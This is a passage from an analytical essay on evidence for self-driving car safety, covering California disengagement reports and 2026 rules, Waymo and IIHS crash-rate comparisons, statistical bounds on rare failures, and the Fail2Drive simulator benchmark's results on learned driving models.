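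*California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026) reports that Waymo will have to show that its cars can handle construction zones and emergency scenes safely before they return to the state's freeways. Until then, Waymo plans to keep testing on freeways with a trained specialist in each car. This protects road crews. But as with any disengagement, if the specialist takes over just before a construction zone's cones, we don't know whether the car would have driven through them.

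## Disengagement reports and crash statistics

The specialists who ride in Waymo's cars on California's freeways take over when a car seems about to make a mistake. Companies testing automated cars in the state have had to report such takeovers for years, and journalists have used the reports to compare the companies. Waymo prefers to publish its crash rate per million miles, which is much lower than that of human drivers. Both statistics cover far more driving than any recall does, but neither was meant to distinguish a lapse in safety from a lapse in competence.

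### What counts as a disengagement

*A matched case-control analysis of autonomous vs human-driven vehicle accidents* (Abdel-Aty and Ding, 2024) describes two kinds of event in the California disengagement reports. Either the vehicle leaves autonomous mode because of a technical problem, or the test driver takes manual control for safety. A company's miles per disengagement is its test miles divided by the number of these events. The reports cover only testing, so they exclude driverless robotaxi trips with paying passengers.

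*Autonomous Vehicles* (Dixit, Chand and Nair, 2016), an early analysis of the reports, attributed 56% of disengagements to system failures, 27% to the driver's initiative and 10% to road infrastructure. These categories overlap, and a recognition failure or a priority failure could fall into either of the first two. "System failure" could mean a crashed computer, a missed pedestrian or a bad plan, while "driver's initiative" describes who acted but not what the car was doing wrong.

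The same study includes only twelve accident reports, but they are more informative because they contain details that a count of disengagements leaves out. The automated car was at fault in one of the accidents, because it wrongly predicted that another vehicle would give way.

### How one system can produce very different figures

Suppose a test car meets a hazard once every 1,000 miles on busy streets and once every 10,000 miles on quiet ones, and would mishandle one hazard in ten. A cautious test driver takes over at every hazard, while a patient one waits until the car is clearly mishandling it.

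| Streets | When the driver takes over | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|
| Busy | At every hazard | 1,000 |
| Busy | Only when the car is failing | 10,000 |
| Quiet | At every hazard | 10,000 |
| Quiet | Only when the car is failing | 100,000 |

The software is the same in every row, but the figure varies a hundredfold. Companies also have some discretion in deciding which takeovers were necessary for safety. If a company classes half of its takeovers as precautionary and leaves them out, its figure doubles.

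Very large gaps probably still reflect a real difference. The gap between Waymo and Uber before the Tempe crash was over 400-fold, which is more than the choices in this example could explain. But even a real gap doesn't show what kind of fault caused it. A car that freezes in front of a row of cones and a car that starts to drive between them each produce one disengagement, although the first is only stuck and the second is breaking a safety constraint. If a car breaks a rule so smoothly that the test driver doesn't notice, it produces no disengagement.

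The figure also creates a bad incentive, since the easiest way to improve it is to tell test drivers to wait longer before they intervene.

### California's new rules

On 28 April 2026, California made what the California Assembly Transportation Committee (2026) calls the most significant update to its autonomous vehicle regulations since the state first allowed driverless testing and deployment in 2018. California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) describes expanded collision reporting and a requirement for data on miles driven. The DMV can now also restrict a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or weather conditions instead of suspending its permit. According to the law firm Covington (2026), the state utilities commission's separate requirements for robotaxi companies did not change.

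The mileage requirement could matter most for research. Calculating a crash rate requires both crash counts and miles driven, and Waymo has been the only large operator to publish enough mileage data. Cruise's and Tesla's crashes are in the federal reports, but outsiders can't calculate crash rates from them.

### Waymo's crashes per mile

Waymo's researchers have published a series of comparisons between its cars and human drivers. The latest to appear in a journal, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel. The researchers sorted crashes into eleven types and found that the largest reduction relative to human drivers was in crashes between vehicles at intersections.

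The human benchmark starts from police crash records and state estimates of miles driven in the counties where Waymo operates. The researchers then adjust it in three ways:

- They keep only passenger vehicles and leave out freeways.
- They give more weight to the parts of each city where Waymo drives most, because crashes are more common in dense areas.
- For injury crashes, they assume that people never report 32% of them to the police, and raise the human rate accordingly. They make no such correction for serious injuries or airbag deployments.

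Waymo applies the same method to newer data on its website. In September 2026 it released figures for 271.3 million driverless miles through June. Carscoops' *Waymo Says Its Cars Are Involved In 95% Fewer Serious Crashes* (2026) took its headline from the result for serious injuries. *Waymo affirme avoir évité 841 blessures en 271 millions de miles* (Loupia, 2026) notes that the company also, for the first time, reported its results as a number of crashes avoided.

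The table gives Waymo's counts, some calculated from its published percentages. I approximated the intervals, allowing for chance variation in Waymo's counts but treating the human benchmark as exact.

| Crashes | Waymo | Expected for human drivers | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 3 | 58 | 95% | 85 to 99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 80 | 437 | 82% | 77 to 85% |
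| Any injury | 183 | 1,024 | 82% | 79 to 85% |
| Injury, vehicles at an intersection | 15 | 404 | 96% | 94 to 98% |
| Injury, single vehicle | 2 | 72 | 97% | 90 to 100% |
| Injury, pedestrian | 7 | 93 | 93% | 84 to 97% |
| Injury, cyclist | 9 | 65 | 86% | 74 to 94% |
| Injury, one vehicle behind another | 88 | 169 | 48% | 36 to 58% |

The 95% reduction in serious crashes is based on three events, so a few more would change the figure noticeably, but the reduction would still be large. Enrico (2026), in *Waymo triplicó los choques de sus robotaxis en Los Ángeles*, reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled as the fleet grew, but the rate per mile fell, so the rising number of crashes is compatible with the reduction.

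### An independent count

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, reached a similar conclusion by a different method. In *Rise of the machines*, Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) used the crash reports that NHTSA has required since 2021. Companies had to report even trivial contacts for most of that period, so the researchers read the accounts of 977 incidents and judged whether a reasonable person would have called the police. They judged that this was true of only 22% of the 736 crashes left after exclusions, including the "maybe" cases.

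Waymo's driverless cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million miles between 2021 and 2024, or 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 per million miles on comparable roads. Waymo's rate was 68% lower, a ratio of 0.32 (95% interval 0.25 to 0.40). For injury crashes, the ratio was 0.19 (0.11 to 0.32).

The results by crash type help explain why Waymo's own figures for rear-end collisions look relatively weak. Waymo's cars ran into the back of another vehicle 0.09 times as often as human drivers did (0.02 to 0.37). Other drivers ran into the back of a Waymo 0.60 times as often, with an interval (0.35 to 1.03) that just includes no difference. The samples for pedestrians and cyclists were too small to be useful. The cyclist ratio was 1.19, based on three crashes, with an interval of 0.38 to 3.69.

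Teoh and colleagues judged that Waymo's car was the main contributor in five of the 64 crashes and possibly in five more. The car was stationary in 28 of the 64. The crash rate therefore measures how well Waymo avoids other people's mistakes at least as much as how often it makes its own. Only about ten crashes provide evidence about its own mistakes.

### How much depends on the benchmark

The two studies differ most about San Francisco. IIHS found a 35% reduction in crashes there, the smallest clear reduction in any city it studied, whereas Waymo reports a 90% reduction in injury crashes, its largest among the three cities with the most miles. The results differ partly because IIHS's figure covers crashes of every severity. The studies also use very different human benchmarks.

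| City | IIHS human injury rate, per million miles | The same, if 32% of crashes go unreported | Waymo's human benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.33 | 1.96 | 1.95 |
| Los Angeles | 1.73 | 2.54 | 2.49 |
| San Francisco | 1.27 | 1.87 | 6.71 |

In Phoenix and Los Angeles, the correction for unreported crashes explains almost the whole gap. In San Francisco, Waymo's benchmark is still 3.6 times as high as IIHS's after the correction. The most likely reason is that IIHS used the whole urbanized area, while Waymo gives more weight to the dense streets where it does most of its driving. Waymo's weighting is sensible, because comparing downtown driving with suburban driving would be unfair. IIHS may also have missed some crashes, since California's records often lack coordinates. But with the lower benchmark for San Francisco, Waymo's overall reduction in injury crashes would be about 71%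 instead of 82%, and the number of crashes avoided would fall from 841 to about 440.

Another complication is that driverless cars are often empty, while an ordinary car always has at least one person in it who could be hurt. In IIHS's sample, 31 of the 64 Waymo cars were empty. *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) reports that nearly half of the company's miles now carry no passenger. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) compared federal reports from every operator with a national sample of police-reported crashes. People were hurt in 66% of human drivers' crashes, 44% of crashes involving occupied driverless cars and 14% of crashes involving empty ones. Jang estimates that empty cars explain about 42% of the apparent difference in severity.

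If Waymo's empty cars had injured people as often as its occupied ones, the company would have had roughly 285 injury crashes instead of 183. Even against the lower San Francisco benchmark, its rate would then be about 54% below the human one. This calculation is deliberately harsh. Waymo points out that its airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and the reduction in airbag crashes is also 82%. Having nobody in the car to injure is also a real benefit, unless the empty trips add much traffic.

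Another criticism is that the average human driver is a low standard. Streetsblog USA (2026) called it "way too low" in its headline on the IIHS study. The average includes people who are drunk, texting or driving aggressively, and Teoh and colleagues themselves caution that a crash rate below this average doesn't make a fleet "safe". Nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive drivers cover, so their crash rate can't be calculated directly.

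Insurance claims offer a partial answer. Over 25.3 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer bodily-injury claims than drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent car models, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Recent models have better safety equipment, but some people still drive them drunk, so the second comparison is only slightly more demanding than the first.

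I think the overall result holds despite these objections. Waymo's cars crash considerably less often than human drivers do on the city streets where Waymo operates, though the exact percentage depends on the benchmark.

### Dawn, dusk and turning

In an earlier study, Abdel-Aty and Ding seemed to identify two conditions in which automated cars do worse. They matched each of 548 crashes of Level 4 vehicles in California with five crashes of human-driven vehicles at the same or a similar location, controlling for the day and time. The odds that a crash happened at dawn or dusk were 5.25 times as high for the automated vehicles (95% interval 2.55 to 10.79), and the odds that the vehicle was turning were 1.99 times as high (1.42 to 2.78).

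News reports and later papers can easily mistake these figures for crash risks, and the study's wording encourages the mistake. The study compares crashes with other crashes, not with miles driven. Suppose that human drivers have 100 crashes over some distance, 10 of them while turning, and that automated cars have 25 over the same distance, five of them while turning. The automated cars have half as many turning crashes. But their odds that a crash involves turning are 5 to 20, compared with 10 to 90 for human drivers, so the odds ratio is 2.25. By this measure, a fleet that is safer than human drivers in every situation, but by the smallest margin when turning, will look worse than them at turning.

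The automated vehicles' higher odds of crashing at dawn or dusk appear only after matching. In the study's full data, 3.5% of their crashes happened at those times, compared with 4.9% of the human drivers' crashes. The researchers had already controlled for the time of day, so the estimate must depend on crashes that happened at similar hours but in different recorded light. The higher odds could reflect a real weakness in the cameras, as the researchers suggest, or differences in how companies and police officers fill in the form.

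The full data also mix very different systems. Of the 2,100 crashes, 1,001 involved Level 2 driver assistance. The matched analysis left those out, but the records of Level 4 vehicles include crashes in which a person was driving. When one of these vehicles rear-ended another car, it was in manual mode 72% of the time.

Later evidence makes a general weakness at turning less likely, at least for driverless cars. Jang found that the share of crashes in which one vehicle turns across another's path was 0.23 to 0.46 times as large for driverless cars as for human drivers. Jang used a language model to classify the crashes and could not directly check its accuracy for this type. Jang also warns that the two studies address different questions, since the newer one covers only driverless operation and separates turning across a path from other turns. Waymo's 96% per-mile reduction in injury crashes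 at intersections also makes such a weakness less likely. Nobody has published a comparable rate for dawn and dusk, because the estimates of human mileage aren't broken down by time of day.

### What no failures in *n* miles can show

None of these rates covers a particular rare situation, and a simple rule shows how little a large total can reveal about one. If a failure happens at random at an average rate of $\lambda$ per mile, the chance of seeing none in $n$ miles is $e^{-\lambda n}$. Setting that chance to 5% gives

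$$e^{-\lambda n} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \lambda = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

So after $n$ miles without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the rate is about $3/n$. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

Waymo had no fatal crashes in the 50 million miles that IIHS studied, which put an upper bound of 0.06 per million miles on its fatal crash rate. The rate for human drivers was 0.022, so Waymo's true rate could still have been nearly three times as high. Showing that it was below the human rate would have taken about 136 million miles without a fatal crash. Waymo had driven 271 million miles by June 2026, and at the same human rate, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over that distance. Waymo does not yet publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers the mileage too small.

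The evidence is weaker for rare situations, because it depends on how many times the fleet has met the situation, and most miles include no such encounter. The next table assumes that the fleet handled every encounter correctly over 271 million miles.

| The situation occurs once every | Encounters | Failure rate the record can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 miles | 27,100 | 1 in 9,000 |
| 1 million miles | 271 | 1 in 90 |
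| 10 million miles | 27 | 1 in 9 |
| 100 million miles | about 3 | Almost any |

The same applies to the long tail as a whole. Xu and colleagues' filter classed about one mile in 3,000 as long-tail, which would be about 90,000 of Waymo's miles. Even if none of the three serious crashes happened on those miles, the upper bound on the rate would be one serious crash every 30,000 miles. That is about 160 times the average human rate, though human drivers presumably also do worse than average on such miles.

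The real bounds are looser for two more reasons. First, the rule assumes that failures are independent, but every car in the fleet runs similar software, and seven of them entered closed freeway lanes on one day. Second, the software keeps changing. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles in four cities by the end of 2025 and about 263 million in the same cities six months later, which is roughly 3.5 million miles a week. At that rate, a version that has been on the road for six weeks has covered about 21 million miles and met a once-per-million-miles situation about 21 times. Even if it handled all 21 safely, that can't rule out a failure rate of one in seven. Miles driven on older versions are relevant only if the update didn't change how the car handles that situation, which is hard to know, as the school-bus violations that followed a change to prediction show.

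### Fewer crashes, more violations

A fleet can easily have fewer crashes than human drivers and still break a particular rule more often. If a vehicle breaks a rule $v$ times per million miles and each violation has a probability $c$ of leading to a crash, the violations add $vc$ crashes per million miles, and $c$ is tiny for most rules.

IIHS's totals are 4.06 crashes per million miles for human drivers and 1.28 for Waymo. In an invented example, human drivers break a certain rule 10 times per million miles, Waymo's robotaxis break it 60 times, and one violation in 10,000 ends in a crash.

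| | Human drivers | Robotaxis |
|---|---|---|
| Violations per million miles | 10 | 60 |
| Crashes caused by them | 0.001 | 0.006 |
| All crashes | 4.06 | 1.28 |

The robotaxis break the rule six times as often, but their crash rate is still 68% lower. Preventing all of these violations would reduce their crashes by less than half a percent. At this rate, the violations would cause one crash every 167 million miles, so the fleet's record up to June 2026 would contain one or two such crashes, and nothing would mark them as part of a pattern.

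In practice the data leave out even more. Waymo's comparison counts a crash only if something touched its vehicle, so passing a stopped school bus, entering a closed lane or blocking an ambulance doesn't count unless there is contact. The comparison also excludes freeways, so a Waymo could have hit a road worker in a closed freeway lane without affecting the published reduction. IIHS excluded incidents on private property and gave a parking gate's arm striking a car as an example of something that wasn't a crash. These exclusions are reasonable for comparing ordinary crash risk, but they remove many of the collisions with gates and chains that led to a recall.

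The crash record is therefore good evidence about one safety constraint, not hitting people and vehicles, in conditions the fleet meets every day. It shows that the fleet is both competent and safe in this respect under those conditions. In the constrained-optimisation test, the record gives an average of the collision part of $J_c$ over all of Waymo's driving, but the two hypotheses differ in what they predict for that part in rare contexts and for the other parts of $J_c$.

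California's new rules may fill part of this gap. Police can now cite a company when its driverless car commits a moving violation (Rodriguez, 2026, *Driverless cars can now get citations; autonomous trucks get testing green light*). These citations should record some violations that end without a crash, though only those an officer notices. Dividing them by the mileage that companies must now report will give violations per mile, but not violations per stopped school bus or per closed lane.

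## The Fail2Drive experiment: the same route with and without a rare event

In a simulator, researchers know exactly how often a car meets each hazard, which they don't know on the road. They can also drive the same stretch of road twice, once with a rare event and once without it. Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz did this with seven learned driving models in *Fail2Drive*, a benchmark released from the University of Tübingen in April 2026.

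### One hundred pairs of routes

Fail2Drive runs in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator commonly used for closed-loop tests. Most CARLA benchmarks test a model on the kinds of scene it trained on, so a good score may reflect memory. Gerstenecker and colleagues chose 100 places across a large simulated town and built two routes at each, averaging 219 metres. The familiar route uses CARLA's standard scenes. The other adds or swaps in one rare element but keeps the same road, starting positions and traffic. Entrants may not train their models on the new scenes or objects.

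The rare elements come from 17 new scenario classes in four categories.

| Category | Classes | Examples | Correct response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | 5 | Roadworks beside the car's lane; a picture of a child on an advertisement | Carry on as normal |
| Visual, lateral | 3 | Roadworks without the usual cones; a car parked at an odd angle | Steer around it |
| Visual, longitudinal | 5 | An animal crossing the road; a partly covered stop sign | Slow down or stop |
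| Behavioural | 4 | Trucks across the whole road; pedestrians walking in the lane | Do something that training rarely showed |

The familiar route doesn't always contain a hazard. Where an animal crosses on the rare route, a pedestrian crosses on the familiar one, so a worse result must come from the animal's unfamiliar shape or appearance. But a fully blocked road is paired with an empty one, so a worse result there combines the effect of the hazard being unfamiliar with the effect of having a hazard at all. In all four behavioural classes, the familiar route lacks whatever makes the new behaviour necessary, so the drops in performance in these classes overstate the effect of unfamiliarity.

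### How the two scores work

Fail2Drive uses two measures that Jia, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Bench2Drive*, adapted for an earlier benchmark. The success rate is the share of routes on which the car reaches its destination in time and without an infraction. The driving score averages a mark out of 100 over $N$ routes:

$$\text{Driving score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} R_i \prod_{j} p_{ij}$$

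Here $R_i$ is the percentage of route $i$ that the car completes, and each $p_{ij}$ is a penalty factor for one infraction on that route. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* sets the factor at 0.50 for hitting a pedestrian, 0.60 for hitting a vehicle, 0.65 for hitting a static object, and 0.70 for running a red light or taking too long to get through a scenario. Both measures leave out the simulator's penalty for driving too slowly, according to *SimLingo* (2025), which introduced one of the seven models.

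A car that hits a truck and then finishes the route scores 60. The same route counts as a failure in the success rate, as it would if the car had clipped a barrier or run over a pedestrian. *PlanT 2.0* (2025), an earlier paper by the Fail2Drive team, points out that the severity of a failure doesn't affect the success rate.

The driving score and the success rate do not measure competence and safety separately, so they are not the $J_r$ and $J_c$ of the constrained-optimisation test. A collision lowers both, and so does a timeout. *AutoAgent0* (2026), which evaluated its own system on Fail2Drive, counted timeouts, blockages and route deviations as failures alongside collisions. A car that stopped permanently in front of a harmless mailbox would therefore fail without endangering anyone.

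The more dangerous choice can even earn a higher driving score. In *Beyond Infraction Scores*, Bulat, Ardelean and Kirby (2026) had several models approach two parked cars that left too little room to pass. SimLingo hit the cars in all 12 runs and averaged 52.2, while the three systems that stopped every time averaged between 37.8 and 40.6. Leaving the route unfinished lowered their scores more than the collisions lowered SimLingo's.

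### Results by model

Gerstenecker and colleagues ran each model three times on every route. The last row of the table gives the results for a rule-based driver they used as a reference.

| Model | Input | Driving score, familiar to rare | Change | Success rate, familiar to rare | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | One camera | 24.7 to 24.5 | −0.8% | 39.1% to 31.4% | −19.7% |
| UniAD | Six cameras | 47.5 to 44.0 | −7.4% | 36.3% to 27.6% | −24.0% |
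| Orion | Six cameras | 53.0 to 51.2 | −3.4% | 52.0% to 46.0% | −11.5% |
| HiP-AD | Six cameras | 74.1 to 67.1 | −9.4% | 70.7% to 56.7% | −19.8% |
| SimLingo | One camera | 82.6 to 71.7 | −13.2% | 79.3% to 55.0% | −30.6% |
| TransFuser++ | Camera and lidar | 83.3 to 75.4 | −9.5% | 78.5% to 61.1% | −22.2% |
| PlanT 2.0 | Exact object positions | 87.8 to 73.3 | −16.5% | 85.0% to 58.0% | −31.8% |
| PDMLite-F2D | Exact simulator data | 95.6 to 94.0 | −1.7% | 97.0% to 95.3% | −1.8% |

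For the seven learned models, the success rate fell by 22.8% on average and the driving score by 8.6%. These are relative changes. In absolute terms, the average success rate fell by 15 percentage points. *BLUE* (2026), a later paper that uses the benchmark, writes the relative change in any measure $M$ as $100(M_{\text{rare}}-M_{\text{familiar}})/M_{\text{familiar}}$.

The two measures diverge mainly because they count collisions differently. Suppose a car drives 100 familiar routes perfectly, then finishes the rare version of each but hits a vehicle on 20 of them. Its success rate falls from 100% to 80%, but its driving score falls only from 100 to 92. The real results are similar. For the four strongest learned models, the driving score fell by 0.45 to 0.54 points for each percentage point of success they lost. If all of that came from newly failed routes, each one lost 45 to 54 points,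 close to the 35 to 50 that a single collision takes off the score for a completed route. Much of the difference therefore comes from the driving score counting the same collisions at about half weight, so its smaller fall isn't evidence that competence held up while safety failed.

TCP's driving score barely changed because it was already below 25 on familiar roads and had little room to fall. For the detailed analysis, Gerstenecker and colleagues therefore kept only the four models that did well on familiar routes: HiP-AD, SimLingo, TransFuser++ and PlanT 2.0. They combined the driving score $D$ and the success rate $S$ into a harmonic mean, $2DS/(D+S)$, which stays close to the lower of the two. On average, this combined score fell by 53.6% in the behavioural category and 33.6% in the visual lateral category, but only 7.2% in the visual longitudinal category and about 4% in the robustness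 category.

PlanT 2.0 had the best scores of any learned model on familiar roads and the largest drop when rare events were added. It gets every object's position from the simulator rather than from cameras, so better detection alone would not have eliminated the drop.

### Blocked roads and painted walls

On a fully blocked road, trucks, vans or hay bales cover both lanes. The car should stop and wait, and after 60 seconds the obstacle disappears. A car that waits can then finish with a full score, so the driving score doesn't reward pushing through here.

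PlanT 2.0 lost 69.5% of its combined score on these routes, the most of the four. Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute this to overfitting, meaning that the model had learned to respond to objects with the sizes and positions that appeared in training. TransFuser++ lost the least, 26.7%. In one of its failures, it correctly detected a vehicle across the road but still planned to continue at full speed, and it hit the vehicle.

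In the wall scenario, four of the five walls carry a life-size picture of a road, and the fifth is brick. All four models fell from a combined score of about 100 to zero. At one wall, SimLingo planned its path along the road in the picture and identified a vehicle in it. At another, it reacted to the wall but tried to get past by changing lanes and crashed.

The picture can't be the whole explanation, because a combined score of zero means that no model succeeded even at the brick wall. TransFuser++ also has lidar, which measures the distance to a surface regardless of what is printed on it, and PlanT 2.0 doesn't use images at all.

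The zero also makes the failure look more complete than it was, because the harmonic mean is zero whenever the success rate is zero, however high the driving score. *RoG-DAgger* (Zhong, Sicking and colleagues, 2026) gives both numbers for a retrained version of SimLingo, which succeeded at one wall in five and had a driving score of 68.5. If the success scored 100, the four failures averaged about 61, roughly what a car gets for hitting one thing and then completing the route. Steering and lane keeping probably still worked, but as in Tempe, that is only weak evidence that the car's competence was intact.

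### What the models had learned to react to

Gerstenecker and colleagues attribute most of the failures to shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that happened to accompany the right answer in training instead of on what made the answer right. The CoinRun agent's habit of running to the end of the level was one such shortcut. In CARLA's standard roadworks, the warning sign and cones always appear with the obstruction, so a model can learn to change lanes when it sees either, without learning that the lane is closed.

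The team tested this by removing parts of the roadworks. Without the main warning sign, TransFuser++'s combined score dropped from 33 to zero. SimLingo lost only about a quarter of its score when the team altered the roadworks, so they were still passable. PlanT 2.0 depended on the cones instead. When the team removed the cones but left the large warning sign in the lane, its score fell from 100 to zero, even though it was given the sign's exact position.

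Other obstacles caused failures because the models did not recognize them. The four models had combined scores between 11 and 23 when the lane contained large objects that none of them had trained on. In one case, the obstacle was clearly visible in TransFuser++'s lidar data, but the model's detector did not detect it.

SimLingo failed differently when a group of pedestrians walked along the lane. Its combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it hit someone in 87% of runs. SimLingo can describe what it is doing, and it often described following a car or cyclist that did not exist. In one run it slowed down, so it had detected something ahead, but it still drove into the group. The other models also tended to follow too closely and hit the pedestrians when the group paused. All four models had learned to follow vehicles, but that skill did not carry over to pedestrians.

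Expectations about who obeys the rules could also be shortcuts. In standard CARLA scenes, only emergency vehicles take the self-driving car's right of way at a junction. SimLingo and PlanT 2.0 crashed more often when an ordinary car took it instead.

The models usually still braked when an unfamiliar animal replaced a pedestrian, particularly if it had long, visible legs like a deer or a zebra. HiP-AD and TransFuser++ more often missed low animals such as pigs and crocodiles.

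SimLingo's stop-sign violations rose from 6% to 33% of runs when stickers or snow covered part of the sign, but this was closer to excess caution than to a lapse in safety. SimLingo still recognised the signs but stopped too far back from the line, which CARLA recorded as a violation.

### Harmless objects

The robustness scenarios test for the opposite mistake, reacting to something that doesn't matter. PlanT 2.0 made a full evasive manoeuvre around roadworks that were not in its lane. It also swerved for a mailbox on the centre line, about where a cone would stand in CARLA's roadworks. SimLingo slowed beside the roadworks and got ready to change lanes, but usually carried on.

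PlanT 2.0's two mistakes together suggest that it had not learned what blocks a lane. Because the cones were missing, it drove into a warning sign that blocked its lane. It also swerved around a mailbox that blocked nothing. If it had correctly identified the objects in its way but given too little weight to avoiding them, it would have hit the sign but not swerved around the mailbox.

Still, the models lost far less on harmless objects than on blocked roads, about 4% against 54% for the behavioural category as a whole. This fits the safety-specific hypothesis, since ordinary driving held up and stopping for danger did not. But the same pattern could also come from a model that ignores every object it doesn't recognise and keeps to its lane. It would drive correctly past every harmless object and hit every unfamiliar blockage, because failing to recognise an object only affects the result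 when carrying on is the wrong response.

Gerstenecker and colleagues find that the models behave roughly like this. In unfamiliar or ambiguous scenes, they have no learned fallback and default to patterns from training, typically following the lane, rather than stopping or waiting. Waymo's cars, by contrast, defaulted to stopping or waiting during the San Francisco power cut.

### Is a safety rule missing, or a skill?

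TransFuser++'s collision on the blocked road comes close to meeting the four conditions for a safety-specific failure. The model detected the vehicle, it could brake, it did not, and it drove well on the same road without the blockage. The first condition is the weakest, because nothing in the published example shows that TransFuser++ had registered that there was no way past the vehicle. There is also no sign of a competing aim. These models mostly learn by imitating recorded driving, and in CARLA's standard training scenes a car can always get past an obstacle, so the training data probably never included a demonstration of giving up and waiting.

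Bulat and colleagues found that TransFuser++ could nevertheless stop in a similar situation. In the test with two parked cars, it stopped in all 12 runs where the gap was too narrow. But it never waited when it had to turn left across a stream of oncoming cars with no usable gap. So it could stop in some scenes but hadn't learned a general rule to stop when the way isn't clear.

One way to separate a missing rule from a missing skill is to add the rule and change nothing else. Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, did this with TFv6, a later model in the TransFuser family. They left the trained model untouched and checked each of its commands against five written rules just before the car carried it out. The most important rule forbids following the planned path into a solid object. If a command breaks a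 rule, the guard replaces it with the nearest one that doesn't. For a command $x_0$ and a set $\mathcal{C}$ of commands that the rules allow, it picks

$$x^* = \underset{x \in \mathcal{C}}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \tfrac{1}{2}\lVert x - x_0\rVert^2$$

With the guard, TFv6's success rate on Fail2Drive's rare routes rose from 70.7% to 81.3%. Collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of routes to 3.0%, and collisions with static objects from 15.0% to 7.7%. The driving score rose only from 79.5 to 80.0, because added penalties for timeouts largely offset the reduction in penalties for crashes.

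This is good evidence that a missing rule caused some of the failures, since the model had learned nothing new. But the guard also adds some recognition, because it brakes for any solid radar return on the planned path, even if the model's own detector has not identified an object there. TFv6 also has radar but had not learned to use it this way.

The guard can slow the car or limit its steering, but it can't find a way around an obstacle. When TFv6 planned a path into oncoming traffic, the guard stopped the car, which then ran out of time. On familiar routes, the guard's unnecessary interventions lowered the combined score by 2.5%. The guard narrowed the gap in success rate between familiar and rare routes from 22.6 percentage points to 11.0. As a rough estimate, rules of this kind close about half the gap, and the rest needs better perception or planning. That estimate is an average over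 all 17 classes, and the split for blocked roads alone could be quite different.

Zhong and colleagues taught SimLingo the skill without using the rules. They let it drive on CARLA's standard training routes until it crashed or was about to, then retrained it on an expert driver's corrections. None of those routes had a fully blocked road, yet the retrained model succeeded on 80% of Fail2Drive's blocked roads, where the original often kept its speed and crashed. The retraining itself took three to four hours. Shah and colleagues' generous standard counts a capability as already present if quick tuning can bring it out, and by that standard SimLingo could already handle blocked roads.

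The retrained model did worse with harmless objects, where its combined score fell from 86.8 to 80.7. On routes with roadworks beside the road, it succeeded only 60% of the time, and Zhong and colleagues suspect it had become too cautious near roadworks. Part of the improvement on blocked roads may therefore come from braking more readily for anything unusual, not from better recognizing which objects are in the way.

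These results make the blocked-road failure look mostly like a narrow competence gap. The models could detect vehicles and brake, but they had not learned to stop when the road had no way through. A defender of the safety-specific hypothesis can correctly reply that, in these models, driving on generalized but stopping did not. This is probably because almost every training scene demonstrates lane following, while none demonstrates waiting at a blockage.

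### How far the results reach

Gerstenecker and colleagues limit their claims to simulation. CARLA's images and physics are only partly realistic, and they argue that robustness in CARLA is necessary but not sufficient for robustness in the real world. The models are also small research systems. SimLingo, for example, builds on a language model with about a billion parameters and drives from a single camera. None of the seven models can ask a remote assistant for help when a wall blocks the road.

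Newer systems do much better. *ROSE-Drive* (November 2026) added a runtime system around existing models. SimLingo's success rate on the rare routes rose from 55% to 89%, and the rate for BridgeDrive, a stronger model, rose from 75% to 94%. The original results therefore understate what current research systems can do, but they still show how a model can fail when it has learned only from ordinary scenes.

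Results for single scenarios come from few runs. Most classes appear to have only five pairs of routes. Each route was run three times, so SimLingo's 87% collision rate with pedestrians was probably 13 out of 15 attempts. CARLA also adds noise. Bulat and colleagues ran one scene five times with the same settings and got driving scores that included 53.7 and 32.2, because small differences in the physics grew after a collision.

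Fail2Drive also doesn't report route completion separately, on the grounds that cars can nearly always finish such short routes. That is reasonable for ranking models, but route completion is the CARLA measure closest to competence in the sense of finishing trips. Without it, readers can't tell from the published scores how much of a drop came from cars that got stuck and how much from cars that crashed and drove on. Other tests report progress and safety separately.

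The rule-based driver, PDMLite-F2D, had a success rate of 95.3% on the rare routes. This shows that a car can solve them, but not that written rules generalize better than learning, because PDMLite-F2D reads exact data from the simulator and the team extended an existing program specifically to handle the new scenarios. The original program would be a fairer comparison, but the results table doesn't include it. Bulat and colleagues tested the extended version on a scene it wasn't written for, in which a vending machine stuck out into the lane by half a metre or slightly more. PDMLite-F2D hit the machine in all 36 runs, although there was always room to pass.

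## Tests that score progress and safety separately, and the effect of training on rare cases

Fail2Drive's two scores each combine progress with safety. Other recent benchmarks score progress and safety separately, as the constrained-optimisation test requires. One research team also retrained driving models on dangerous scenes to see what would improve.

### Progress and safety in 230 rare scenes

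In *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026) added people and vehicles that behave oddly to street scenes from nuPlan, a public collection of recorded driving with its own simulator. The resulting benchmark, SemanticPlan, has more than 230 scenes of over 50 types, such as a child breaking free from a parent and running into the road, a drunk person staggering into traffic, and people drying crops on half the road. A language model controls each added person or vehicle by choosing its next movement every two seconds.

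The team ran eight planners without retraining them on the new scenes. The simulator supplies the position of every road user, so no planner could fail by not detecting one. Progress measures how far the car gets along its route. Safety is zero if the car causes a collision, and otherwise measures how well the car stays on the drivable surface. The overall score averages the product of the two.

| Planner | Type | Progress | Safety | Overall |
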